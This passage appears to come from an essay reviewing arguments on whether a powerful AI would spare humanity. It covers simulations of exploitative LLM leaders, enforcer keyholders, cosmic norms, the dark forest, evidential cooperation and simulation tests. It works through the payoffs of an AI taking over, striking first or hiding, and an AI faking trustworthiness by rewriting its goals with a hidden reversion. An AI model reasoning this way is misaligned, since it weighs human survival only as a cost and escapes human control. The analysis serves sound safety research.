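Later simulations have had mixed results. In *MASS* (2026), agents devoted about 23% of their resources to conflict before a government emerged and less than 10% afterward. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Emergence World, where AI agents live in a simulated town and make their own laws, with no outside enforcement. Being able to make laws didn't stop a town of Grok agents from becoming extremely violent and losing all ten inhabitants within four days. A Gemini town kept all ten, despite conflict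 and property damage.

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) let 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna choose their own leaders. Agents could share a fixed cost by joining a group, but the group's leader could take money from them. Exploited members left at the next opportunity and might later return. Half of the ten simulations began with one leader in charge of everyone, yet none settled under a single ruler. Groups grew, their leaders exploited the members, and the groups broke up and formed again. At least two medium-sized groups existed in 117 of the 200 periods.

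The leaders kept most of the gains. In the simulations that began with one leader, members as a whole ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed independent. When all agents started independent, members kept about 8% of the gains from cooperation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, on the same decisions. It began new exploitation in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna, and more often reasoned that it could replace members who left.

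### Who would bind the enforcer?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model helps explain why a large group has trouble controlling its leader. Suppose a group splits a cost of 1 equally. Losing one member raises the leader's share from 0.33 to 0.5 in a group of three, but by only about 0.001 in a group of 30. With the values in their simulations, the threat that an exploited member will leave for good deters a leader only in groups of seven or fewer. A worldwide enforcer would be even harder to discipline, since no one could leave.

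Some designs replace the ruler with automatic enforcement. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a system of smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement once its conditions are met. An AI that broke an agreement would automatically lose a deposit, which *AgentCity* calls "the sword without the sovereign". This could work for ordinary business. But the deposit must be worth more than the gain from cheating, and an AI that could take over the world has nothing valuable enough to deposit. It could also attack the computers that run the contracts.

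Dividing the enforcer's power is another option. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), researchers gave AI agents government jobs under three systems that distributed authority differently. The system generally mattered more than which model filled the jobs, but sufficiently capable models could override the system's effect when the constraints were weak. A world enforcer would be a very capable model, so its constraints would have to be strong from the start.

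Suppose three AIs hold keys to the enforcer's weapons, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. The chance that at least one becomes corrupt that year is 27%. One corrupt keyholder could misuse the weapons if any one key is enough to use them, or block legitimate enforcement if all three are necessary. Requiring two of the three keys cuts both risks to 2.8%. If the keyholders are copies of the same model with the same flaws, the risks could be closer to 10%.

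Even a 2.8% annual risk is far too high for a permanent ruler. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one opportunity for misuse within a century is about 94%. The parties would need much more reliable keyholders and a way to replace any who became corrupt, but whoever controlled their replacement would also have power over the enforcer.

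## Should an AI prepare to meet older civilisations?

Even an AI that dominated the solar system might be weak compared with powers elsewhere in the galaxy. According to *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), the median rocky planet in our galaxy is probably about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If a civilisation on such a planet built a superintelligence, it may have done so before the first animals lived on Earth. An AI that plans far ahead therefore has to consider whether it will one day meet something stronger than itself, and whether that power will care how the AI treated people.

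### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom argues that a cosmic host probably exists because it could exist in several ways. The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilisations have probably arisen somewhere in it. Some physical theories imply that there are many universes. Someone might be running our world as a computer simulation, or there might be a god. Humans might also create members of the host by building superintelligences.

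Only some of these possibilities could lead to a meeting. In an infinite universe a cosmic host is almost certain to exist, but nearly all of its members would be too far away for an AI from Earth to reach. Bostrom thinks the part of the universe we can observe may well contain no other civilisation. An AI could therefore be confident that a cosmic host exists but doubt that it would ever meet its members. Some people think it would still have reason to cooperate with beings it could never observe, but it needs to prepare for a meeting only if there are civilisations within reach.

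The host may care about places it doesn't control. It might want the people there to live well, or want them to act in a certain way because other members of the host would respond to what they did. It might also choose not to intervene even where it could. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if a legal serum could guarantee that, they might not use it, out of respect for the child's freedom to choose.

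Members of the host may develop cosmic norms, much as countries have developed rules about the conduct of war. Advanced civilisations might share values because they have similar technology and similar AI advisers, or they might negotiate rules despite different values. Even enemies can want the same rule. In Bostrom's example, two countries at war both wish a strong arbitrator would force them to stop. He also allows that members of the host might fight or ignore one another.

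He gives prudential and moral reasons to respect cosmic norms if they exist. The prudential reason is that the host may be able to affect whether we get what we want. One moral reason is that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. Another is that they might deserve respect in the way that other people's wishes do. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a traveller has a reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. And if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, older and more intelligent beings are more likely than we are to have discovered them.

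Bostrom calls an agent that follows these norms a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate widely, contribute to the welfare of others and use only a permitted share of resources for its own purposes. It would not decide for itself how much its interests should count. The host might give every civilisation one vote, or give more votes to older civilisations or those with more computing power, and a newcomer should not insist on the scheme it prefers. Bostrom suspects that even the attitude of trying to get as much as possible could be a fault in a newcomer, and writes that "game theory may be morally suspect".

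### From advice for humans to a strategy for AI

Most of Bostrom's advice here is for humans. He thinks people should try to build a superintelligence that will become a good cosmic citizen, just as parents raise children to respect the norms of their community. He adds that the host may want people to build one, because a superintelligence could work out the cosmic norms and apply them where the host could not reach. The host might therefore dislike a delay that made it likely that humans would never build superintelligence, but it might welcome a shorter delay that made the AI safer.

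An AI that already exists faces a different decision, which is whether to follow cosmic norms. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand the prudential reasons for following them and to act on those reasons. Moral reasons would influence it only if it cared about morality, and by his orthogonality thesis it might not. A misaligned AI without moral motives would be a good cosmic citizen only as long as it expected to gain from being one.

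A good cosmic citizen could also be bad for humans. Bostrom points out that most of the host's members might be AIs that their makers failed to align. If such failures usually produced AIs with the same goal, the existing members might welcome one more, even if it wanted as many resources as it could get. He thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about what it wanted. An AI with goals that limited resources could satisfy would be easier to live with than one that wanted everything, whether or not its makers had intended those goals.

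### How norms could form across great distances

An AI that tries to follow cosmic norms relies on a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Other civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate over very large distances and must have stable preferences about what happens far away. Those preferences must give the AI a moral or prudential reason to comply, and the AI must be able to find out what they are.

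If the AI thinks each assumption is 80% likely given the ones below it, all five together are 33% likely. At 50% each, they are 3% likely. Even the lowest rung is uncertain, since octopuses and slime moulds cope well with their surroundings without anything like human planning, and alien minds might be just as different from ours. On the highest rung, the AI may not be able to work out what the host wants by thinking alone, and might have to find another civilisation and observe it.

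#### Norms and domination

A norm is a standard that several agents know about, expect one another to follow, and maintain by punishing violations or restraining themselves. If a rule exists only because a much stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk, the relationship is one of domination. The AI would have a prudential reason to obey in either case, but a newcomer that followed norms could also expect some protection, because norms restrain the strong as well as the weak. A dominant power could change its demands at any time, so even a newcomer that had always obeyed would be no safer than people who surrendered to a conqueror without receiving any promise.

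#### Contact and influence

Norms could form through contact, as they do between neighbouring states. Expanding civilisations would eventually meet at borders, where they could trade, watch each other and retaliate. Their agreements would probably cover things both sides could check, such as how close their probes may come. Neither side could easily see deep inside the other's territory, so these agreements may not protect humans, who would need a norm about how an AI treats weaker beings within its own borders.

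A civilisation could also influence regions it did not rule. During the Cold War, the United States shaped the policies of many countries without annexing them, partly by offering trade and military protection that it could later withdraw. Such influence often takes fewer resources than conquest. An older civilisation could similarly share its knowledge only with newcomers that met its standards. But if messages took thousands of years to arrive, the older civilisation could not bargain over every case, so it would need a simple policy that newcomers could learn about or guess in advance.

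Bostrom compares a newcomer to an immigrant, who may have a moral reason to obey a country's laws even where nobody would notice a violation. The comparison works well if the AI is joining civilisations of roughly equal power that deal with one another often and can check one another's conduct, since these conditions also help people maintain norms. It works badly for an AI that is alone in its region. An immigrant can read the law, ask a neighbour what it means and expect the police to come within hours, whereas the AI would have to guess the law and enforcement might take a million years. A civilisation a billion years older would also have a much larger power advantage over the AI than any country has over an immigrant, which makes domination more likely than a norm.

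Some civilisations might have no interest in making rules. They might live quietly at home, or shut down most of their computers for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Others might leave younger civilisations alone so that each develops in its own way. An AI that met only civilisations like these would gain nothing from them by having behaved well.

### The case for a clean record

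An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to meet its equals one day. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that such an AI might treat life on Earth well because this would give them a useful signal about its goals. The AI would find it hard to hide its goals in other ways, because once it had spread over many light-years, its distant parts could not coordinate quickly enough to keep up a pretence.

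Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses a similar argument to AI systems themselves. He thinks an AI could give people a good future with about a millionth of its resources, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021) reports his view that alien AIs would judge whether to trust an AI from Earth by how it had behaved in earlier dealings.

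Even a remote chance of being judged is enough to justify spending a millionth of the AI's resources on people. Suppose a bad record would lose the AI half of everything it values. The spending is then worthwhile if it has more than a 2 in a million chance of preventing that loss. If the AI thought there was a 3% chance of a host with norms it could discover, and a one in a thousand chance that it would meet such a host and be judged, the combined chance would be about 30 in a million.

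The same argument gives the AI much less reason not to take over in the first place, because it would be giving up far more than a millionth of its resources. Suppose the linear and satiable AIs could each get 1% of all resources by cooperating, or be certain to win a bid for dominance but risk an older civilisation later confiscating everything as a punishment. If we ignore what the AI enjoys before the confiscation, the satiable AI should refrain from taking over if it thinks the punishment is more than 9% likely, while the linear AI should refrain only if it thinks the punishment is more than 99% likely.

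#### The effect of delay

These figures also treat a distant punishment as if it were immediate. Suppose the meeting is a million years away and the AI values each year 0.001% less than the year before. A loss at the meeting would then count for about 0.0045% of its full size. The AI would need at least a 4.4% chance of judgement, instead of 2 in a million, to justify spending a millionth of its resources. If it discounted each year by 0.01%, even certain judgement would not justify that use of resources. The meeting could also be much further away. Naudé (2023) says in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that some scientists think we may meet another expanding civilisation within 500 million years.

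An AI that did not discount the future would avoid this problem, but it would still have to allow for the chance that something else would destroy it first.

#### Helping the weak in the hope of help from the strong

A more ambitious version of the argument is that cooperating even with much weaker agents is the best policy over the very long run. Any agent might be weaker than some other agent. If each treats weaker agents as it hopes stronger ones will treat it, all except the strongest can benefit. Korhonen mentions simulations in which peaceful civilisations tended to outcompete aggressive ones.

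This policy can unravel like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The strongest agent has nobody above it, so it has no selfish reason to help anyone. If the second strongest knows this, it expects no help and has no reason to give any, and the same reasoning applies to the third. The policy is more stable if no agent knows its own rank. In a universe 13.8 billion years old, a new AI would be rash to assume it was the strongest agent anywhere. But it might reasonably conclude it would never meet a stronger one, because civilisations could be rare and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

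It is also unclear why a stronger civilisation would reward good behaviour. It could gain from robbing a newcomer whether the newcomer had been kind or cruel to the beings it ruled. It would spare a well-behaved newcomer only if it cared about such conduct, wanted a trustworthy partner or feared that something more powerful would judge it in turn.

### What a record would prove

Older civilisations could judge an AI's past only if they could find out about it. The AI might destroy or forge every archive on Earth, but it could not retrieve light that had already left the planet. A civilisation 1,000 light-years away with good enough telescopes could see events on Earth 1,000 years after they happened. Such a civilisation might also have observers closer by. Korhonen notes that a civilisation a billion years old would have had time to place automated sentinels around most of the stars in the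 galaxy.

Even an accurate record would be weak evidence of the AI's character if keeping it clean took only a millionth of the AI's resources. Both a kind AI and a selfish one that expected an inspection would spare people. A bad record would be much more informative. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about honesty. If everyone could cast a spell forcing themselves to tell the truth, people would distrust anyone who refused. An AI might likewise spare humans because destroying them would make it look unusually dangerous.

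Miller and colleagues also identify a serious weakness in arguments from reputation. An AI that can rewrite its goals can take what it wants now and make itself trustworthy later, just before it needs partners. Other agents would know this and pay less attention to its past, which gives the AI even less reason to behave well beforehand. Older civilisations could respond by judging newcomers on what they did while they thought they were alone, and ignoring later changes to their goals. They would have some reason to, since an AI that changed its goals to win their trust might have hidden a program to change them back later.

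An AI might also prefer never to depend on equals. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. An AI that cares slightly more about being a good ally attracts better partners, so the others have to change their goals in the same direction or die. In the end they all give up almost everything they originally wanted. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit these changes, but each would be tempted to cheat. An AI that foresaw such a future would have a reason to dominate as large a region as possible before it met anyone.

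#### Good behaviour towards equals only

Cosmic norms might allow an AI to dominate Earth. In 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed in Berlin on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African government took part, and the rules mainly helped the Europeans avoid fighting one another. A government could follow them and still treat its colonies brutally. Similarly, the host's norms might protect only its own members. An AI could then keep every agreement with its equals and still do whatever it liked to humans.

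The AI would not know this in advance, which Turchin argues is a reason for caution. If it spares people, it can still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. He uses this to answer the objection that remote possibilities cancel out because some older power might conceivably want humans dead.

This gives the AI a reason to keep humanity in existence, but not necessarily to treat people well. The open letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* gives future AIs reasons to preserve humanity. A reply with the same title accepts that some of those reasons favour keeping a few people, but says they don't require anything close to today's population. A reader of the original letter worried that an AI acting on such reasons might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living. Judges who cared about this would need to look at how people lived as well as whether they survived.

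### The dark forest

Alien civilisations may be silent because they are afraid. Andrews (2025), in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, presents this as one proposed solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of aliens in such an old and vast universe. The idea is named after Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through the trees who shoots any other hunter he finds.

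Naudé explains that the hypothesis has two premises. The first is that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, especially when they are too far apart to talk easily. The second is that a weak civilisation could suddenly become much stronger, for example by building a superintelligence.

He illustrates the hypothesis with two simple games. In the first, Earth can broadcast a signal or stay silent. If it broadcasts, a nearby civilisation can reply, stay silent or destroy Earth. That civilisation gains from destroying Earth because this removes a possible future threat, and neither side gains or loses from any other outcome. The aliens would therefore respond to a broadcast by striking, so Earth does best to stay silent. In the second game, the aliens know about Earth and can strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth can strike them and would gain from it, so the aliens strike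 first.

An AI that accepted this reasoning would hide, and it would attack any civilisation it could destroy. It could also become more dangerous to people. Humans send out radio signals and sometimes try to contact aliens, so an AI that wanted Earth silent would have a reason to take control.

Fast weapons make the fear more reasonable. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel moving so close to the speed of light that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does, giving its target almost no warning. According to Korhonen, a one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. He thinks civilisations confined to a single star system have the most reason to be afraid, because they are so easy to destroy. An AI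 that had just taken over the solar system would be in this position until it had copies around other stars.

#### Why striking first might fail

Naudé's games give a peaceful reply no value and a successful strike no risk, so they favour violence from the start. Suppose a strike is worth 5, peaceful contact is worth 3 through trade, and a survivor or witness who retaliates inflicts a loss of 100. If retaliation has a probability of w, striking is better only when

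5 − 100w > 3,

which means that w must be below 2%. Even if peace were worth nothing, a chance of retaliation above 5% would be enough to deter the strike.

Korhonen argues that an attacker could seldom be sure of escaping retaliation. A civilisation 500 light-years away would see Earth as it was 500 years ago, and a weapon travelling at half the speed of light would take another 1,000 years to arrive. The target would have had 1,500 years to build defences and spread to other worlds without the attacker's knowledge. A friendly message might also be bait, sent by a stronger civilisation to find out who responds with violence.

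Korhonen compares this situation to the early Cold War. In 1954, a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it could build enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. The logic was the same as in the dark forest, but the United States did not attack, partly because some Soviet bombs would probably have got through. The comparison is weaker for civilisations that differ in age by a billion years, since the older one might have nothing to fear. Korhonen replies that it would then have little reason to attack. This is reassuring about attacks made out of fear, but it doesn't address an AI that wants the other civilisation's resources.

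#### Unseen third parties

Finding one civilisation nearby would also be evidence that there are others. Suppose an AI thinks civilisations are equally likely to be rare or common, and that it would have a 1% chance of finding a neighbour if they were rare and a 50% chance if they were common. If it found one, it should then be about 98% confident that they are common. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that something may be preventing so many civilisations from destroying one another. If both sides of a first contact reasoned this way, they would have less reason to fear an attack. But the others might be safe only because they hide, in which case a civilisation that revealed itself would lose that protection.

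*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews sixteen earlier analyses of this decision, ten of which assume everyone knows exactly who is involved. Dam drops this assumption. In one example, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found another that is certain to attack it. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step if nobody attacks. Its own strike has a 90% chance of destroying the enemy, and each enemy attack has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. The agent can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of the three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

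An unseen third party could reverse this result, for example by attacking the agent if it strikes and helping it if it doesn't. In the worst case, striking would leave the agent almost 0.9 steps worse off than doing nothing. Striking is therefore sure to be the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if it thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is at most

0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445, or 44.5%.

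Over a couple of hundred steps, this limit falls to 3.9%. The case for striking first becomes less secure as an agent plans further ahead, even against a known aggressor.

The same uncertainty weakens the case for peace. Dam proves that if an agent assumes nothing about unseen parties, the limit is below 50% for cooperation too. In another example, an agent strikes a harmless neighbour, which reveals the agent's location to a weak enemy. The weak enemy attacks before a stronger one would, with about a 10% chance of success. This makes the stronger enemy slightly less likely to find the agent still alive, which is just enough for the stronger enemy to prefer a different target. On average, the agent is present at the start of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

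An AI could reject the advice to strike and still decide to hide. Korhonen warns that other civilisations might see fast interstellar probes as weapons, so an AI that expanded slowly and armed itself only for defence would give them less reason to fear it. Complete silence would be even safer if all its neighbours were hostile, but it would prevent the AI from trading with any friendly ones or learning their norms.

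## Can an AI gain by cooperating with beings it cannot observe?

An AI that hides from its neighbours, or has none within reach, cannot trade with other civilisations or ask them what they want. Some researchers argue that it could still have a selfish reason to help them, because its decisions are evidence of what similar minds decide. Another argument is that an AI should behave well because it may be in a simulation where something more powerful is testing it. If either argument is sound, it applies even to an AI that has overcome every rival it can see.

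### A dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose an AI plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself. They run on separate computers and cannot communicate. Each can give up 1 point to give the other 5. If both help, each gains 4 points, and if neither does, each gets nothing.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Nothing the AI does now affects its copy's decision, so helping lowers the AI's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. An AI that follows this theory therefore refuses, its copy refuses for the same reason, and both get nothing.

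Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, given what that choice reveals about the world. If the AI helps, that is strong evidence that a mind almost identical to its own also helps. Helping therefore has an expected value of nearly 4, compared with about 0 for refusing, so the AI helps.

A looser resemblance can be enough. Let c be the cost of helping and b the benefit of being helped. Let p₁ be the probability that the other agent helps, given that the AI does, and p₀ the probability that it helps, given that the AI refuses. Helping is worth p₁b − c and refusing is worth p₀b, so the AI should help when

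p₁ − p₀ > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the other agent must be more than 20 percentage points more likely to help if the AI helps (p₁) than if it doesn't (p₀). An agent that makes the same choice as the AI 80% of the time meets this condition, because p₁ − p₀ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but one that matches it only 55% of the time does not, because the difference is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. A causal decision theorist ignores this difference, because the AI's choice does not cause it.

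### Cooperation across a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) derived an equivalent rule and applied it to agents that will never meet. If the universe is large enough, it contains many minds that reason alike but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose the same way. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* gives the general advice to benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with one's own.

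Suppose an AI wants ocean floors mapped everywhere in the universe. It has nearly finished mapping Earth's, so another year of surveying would add little. A second AI, near a star the first can never reach, wants forests. It has planted nearly every patch of good soil on its planet but has never surveyed the seas. The first AI could easily plant trees on Earth, and the second could easily survey its planet's seas. If both do so, each gets more of what it wants, although neither will ever see the other's work.

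Cooperation with unobservable beings works only for agents that care about places beyond their reach, as *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* acknowledges. An AI that wanted only a map of Earth's ocean floor would gain nothing from surveys that distant agents did elsewhere. The AI must also guess what distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks that the study of biological and cultural evolution offers weak clues and that a superintelligence would guess much better than people can.

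ECL differs from ordinary cooperation in two further ways. First, an AI can have reason to help agents that could never help it, because its choice is evidence that others will be equally generous, including some that can help it. Second, pretending to help is useless. An AI that earned trust on Earth by convincingly pretending to cooperate would benefit, but under ECL its pretence would be evidence that distant agents were pretending too.

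### Many weak resemblances

Most distant minds will resemble the AI much less than a copy does, but Oesterheld argues that their number can make up for this. If an AI's decision to help makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to help, the AI can expect 10 million more helpers.

However, the AI's decision is also evidence about agents that share its goal, and when those agents help others, they do less for that goal. Suppose a million AIs want oceans mapped and a million want forests mapped. Each can add 1 to its own goal or 5 to the other. If one ocean AI's decision to help makes each forest AI 0.1 percentage points more likely to help, it can expect 1,000 more of them to map oceans, which adds 5,000 to its goal. If the other ocean AIs also become 0.1 points more likely to help, about 1,000 more of them will map forests instead of oceans, which subtracts 1,000. Helping still produces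 a net gain of about 4,000 for the ocean AI's goal.

But if the ocean AIs resemble one another more closely, and each becomes one percentage point more likely to help, the goal loses about 10,000 and gains only 5,000. In a large population, the 20% threshold therefore applies to a ratio. For helping to benefit the AI's goal, its choice must raise the chance that agents with a different goal help by more than a fifth as much as it raises that chance for agents with the same goal.

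DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the ratio is high enough, because agents' decisions may well correlate much more with those of agents who share their values. He therefore doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and probably superintelligences too. Oesterheld had argued that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values, much as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals. His example was that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. This shows that agents with different values can share a decision theory, but it doesn't show how strongly their choices correlate, and there is no agreed method for measuring that.

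### Can an AI's choice be evidence worth acting on?

Many philosophers reject the first step, cooperation with the near-copy. The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box that holds a small prize. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both boxes, since the choice can't change whether the large prize is there. Oesterheld reports that in a survey published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, and that specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

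Critics argue that evidential reasoning confuses signs with causes. In an example from Yudkowsky, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum offers some protection, whether or not someone has the gene. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against it.

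Oesterheld replies that similar agents' choices match for a different reason, because the agents work through the same problem in the same way. Some decision theories distinguish these cases and recommend both chewing the gum and helping the copy. He adds that evidential decision theory may itself allow chewing. If the gene works by giving people a craving, a decision based on reading the study provides little evidence about whether someone has the gene.

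An AI that follows causal decision theory would sometimes change how it reasons. If it knew that someone would copy it tonight and make the copies play against one another tomorrow, it would commit itself today to helping, since this would cause its copies to help. But no commitment could cause distant minds that already exist to help. Experiments can't settle the dispute. When two copies help each other and both benefit, a causal decision theorist can say that each would have gained even more by refusing to help.

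Even an AI that accepts evidential reasoning can lose its reason to cooperate by learning too much about what others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict almost perfectly how people play such games, and who tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will probably refuse to help. That player's own choice is then almost no evidence of what the others will do. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An AI with powerful telescopes, or with excellent theories of how civilisations develop, might lose its reason to cooperate in the same way.

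Some decision theorists would avoid this by having the AI follow the policy it would have committed to before it learned the facts. Their standard example is a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

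An agent that follows this policy pays even after seeing tails, when refusing would save it $100. An AI built this way could keep cooperating after it learned that it was unusually powerful. Whether a real AI would reason like this depends on how people build and train it.

### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, agents with no causal connection model each other, and each helps only if it predicts that the other will help in return. This is harder than ECL because each agent's model must include the other's model of it, which can lead to the endless loop that Danielson's programs faced. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, agents in acausal trade usually want to verify that their partners are cooperating, while agents practising ECL do not. Detailed knowledge of a partner makes acausal trade easier but can remove the uncertainty that ECL relies on.

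In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggested designing an AI to be an attractive partner for such trades, as a fallback in case developers could not give it good values. The AI would have a "porous" value, meaning one that concerns an enormous region but can be satisfied using almost no room in any part of it. For instance, it might want each alien superintelligence to create a particular one-megabyte file, which Bostrom calls a cookie. The aliens could do this with very few resources, and in return the AI would use some of its own resources as they wished. Any that cared about humans could have it look after the people on Earth.

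In Bostrom's example, the attempt to give an AI good values fails and produces a paperclip maximiser, but the porous value survives. The AI's utility is

U = N × (1 + 0.1 × f),

where N is the number of paperclips and f is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that make the file. (Bostrom adds a tiny extra term that makes no difference here.) Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies. If 1% of the alien AIs make the file, its utility rises by 0.1%, so it would give up as much as 0.1% of its galaxies, or 100 million, to bring this about. Bostrom then assumes that the aliens obtain only 1% of this amount, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. That leaves 100 galaxies for humans. Bostrom's own answer is a thousand, because he says the AI would trade away a billion galaxies, ten times what his formula implies.

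The file would be difficult to choose, because alien superintelligences would have to be able to guess it, but civilisations like ours should not be able to produce it by accident. If many young AIs wanted the same file, each could give nothing in return and hope that another would. Bostrom suggests that the AI should count only files made specifically to trade with it. Aliens might also create many copies of themselves to gain influence, so he counts only AIs that arose independently.

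This is a proposal for developers, and it gives an AI without the porous value no new reason to cooperate. Bostrom notes that an ordinary paperclip maximiser might not trade at all, for example if it valued only paperclips it made itself.

### The possibility of a test

An AI might also spare people because it suspected that someone was testing it. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed publicly promising future rogue AIs that if people built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI would not know whether it was one of these simulations.

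Turchin builds on this idea in his message to future AIs, arguing that the friendly superintelligence could be anywhere in the universe. He adds that it would be willing to put far more resources into simulations than a rogue AI would put into resisting the threat, because it cares greatly about people and the rogue AI loses very little by sparing them.

Turchin puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 50% or more. He relies on Bostrom's argument that advanced civilisations could run so many simulated worlds that most minds like ours would live in one. He then gives a 10% chance that such a simulation tests the AI's behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test concerns how it treats its creators. Together these give

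0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it keeps all its resources and 0 if the testers switch it off, and sparing people takes a millionth of its resources. Sparing them has an expected utility of 0.999999, compared with 0.995 for destroying them and running a 0.5% risk of being switched off. The expected loss the AI avoids by sparing them is 5,000 times the utility it gives up.

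A 0.5% chance of being tested is much too low to prevent a takeover. As with punishment by an older civilisation, even a satiable AI that was certain of victory would refrain only if it thought punishment was more than 9% likely.

Donald Hobson objected that an AI that values only what happens in the real world should act as if it were there. If it is in a simulation, nothing it does affects its goal, so it loses nothing when the testers switch it off. For such an AI, the 0.5% is irrelevant and sparing people only uses up resources. Turchin replies that designers may test an AI in a simulation before they release a copy. Passing the test would then affect the real world, so even a causal decision theorist would have reason to behave well. This reply applies only to tests that lead to a release.

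#### What would the testers want?

Turchin expects an AI that builds a successor to test whether the successor will turn against its creator. The creator here is the older AI, not humanity, so a paperclip maximiser might switch off a successor that wasted resources on people.

Let s be the chance that testers punish an AI for harming people and t the chance that they punish it for sparing them. If both punishments cost the AI everything, sparing people is worthwhile when

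s − t > 0.000001.

If s is 0.5% and t is 0.4%, the AI should still spare people. If it has no idea which kind of tester is more likely, the chances cancel out. Turchin points out that an AI can kill people later but cannot bring them back. This is a reason to wait while it finds out more, though what it finds could still favour either choice.

The threat also weakens with time. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 99% chance that any test would end by a certain date. If the date passes and nothing happens, the chance that it is in a test falls from 0.5% to about 0.005%. If a second such date passes, the chance falls to about one in two million, which no longer justifies spending a millionth of its resources.

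Turchin suggests that testers could mislead an AI about its age and power, so that it might believe it had conquered a galaxy while the test was still running. They could also nest one simulation inside another, so that an AI that escaped could not be sure it had reached the real world. However, an AI that appeared to have a galaxy's worth of computers would be hard to fool. It could run enormous calculations and check the answers, and the testers would need comparable computing power to produce correct ones.

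### Who benefits?

ECL gives an AI no direct reason to help anyone who doesn't practise it. Oesterheld accepts that this leaves out young children, animals and convinced causal decision theorists. It probably leaves out most other people too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had 20 people play a similar game in 1983, and 14 refused to cooperate. The six who cooperated gave other reasons, such as not wanting "to go on record in an international journal as a defector".

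Later experiments offer some evidence that people reason evidentially without realising it. In one prisoner's dilemma, 97% of players defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% did so when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% defected when they didn't know. Players may have treated their own choice as evidence of the other's only while the other's was unknown, though the usual explanation is that people are irrational. Oesterheld notes that a compromise of this kind normally gives agents weight in proportion to their power, and humans living under a dominant AI would have very little power.

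People could still benefit if distant agents cared about them. Sparing humanity would take so few resources that even slight concern might be enough. But agents that wanted the universe to contain happy societies might not mind which ones, and the AI could satisfy them by replacing humans with beings that were happier or needed fewer resources. Bostrom's proposal would do more for the people already alive if some alien AIs cared about them in particular, because those AIs could leave the details to the local AI, which could observe what these people needed.

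Making an AI more cooperative towards distant civilisations need not make it safer on Earth, since it could treat them generously and still take over here. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* considers ways to improve how a misaligned AI treats such civilisations, for example by avoiding training that makes it spiteful or unwilling to compromise.

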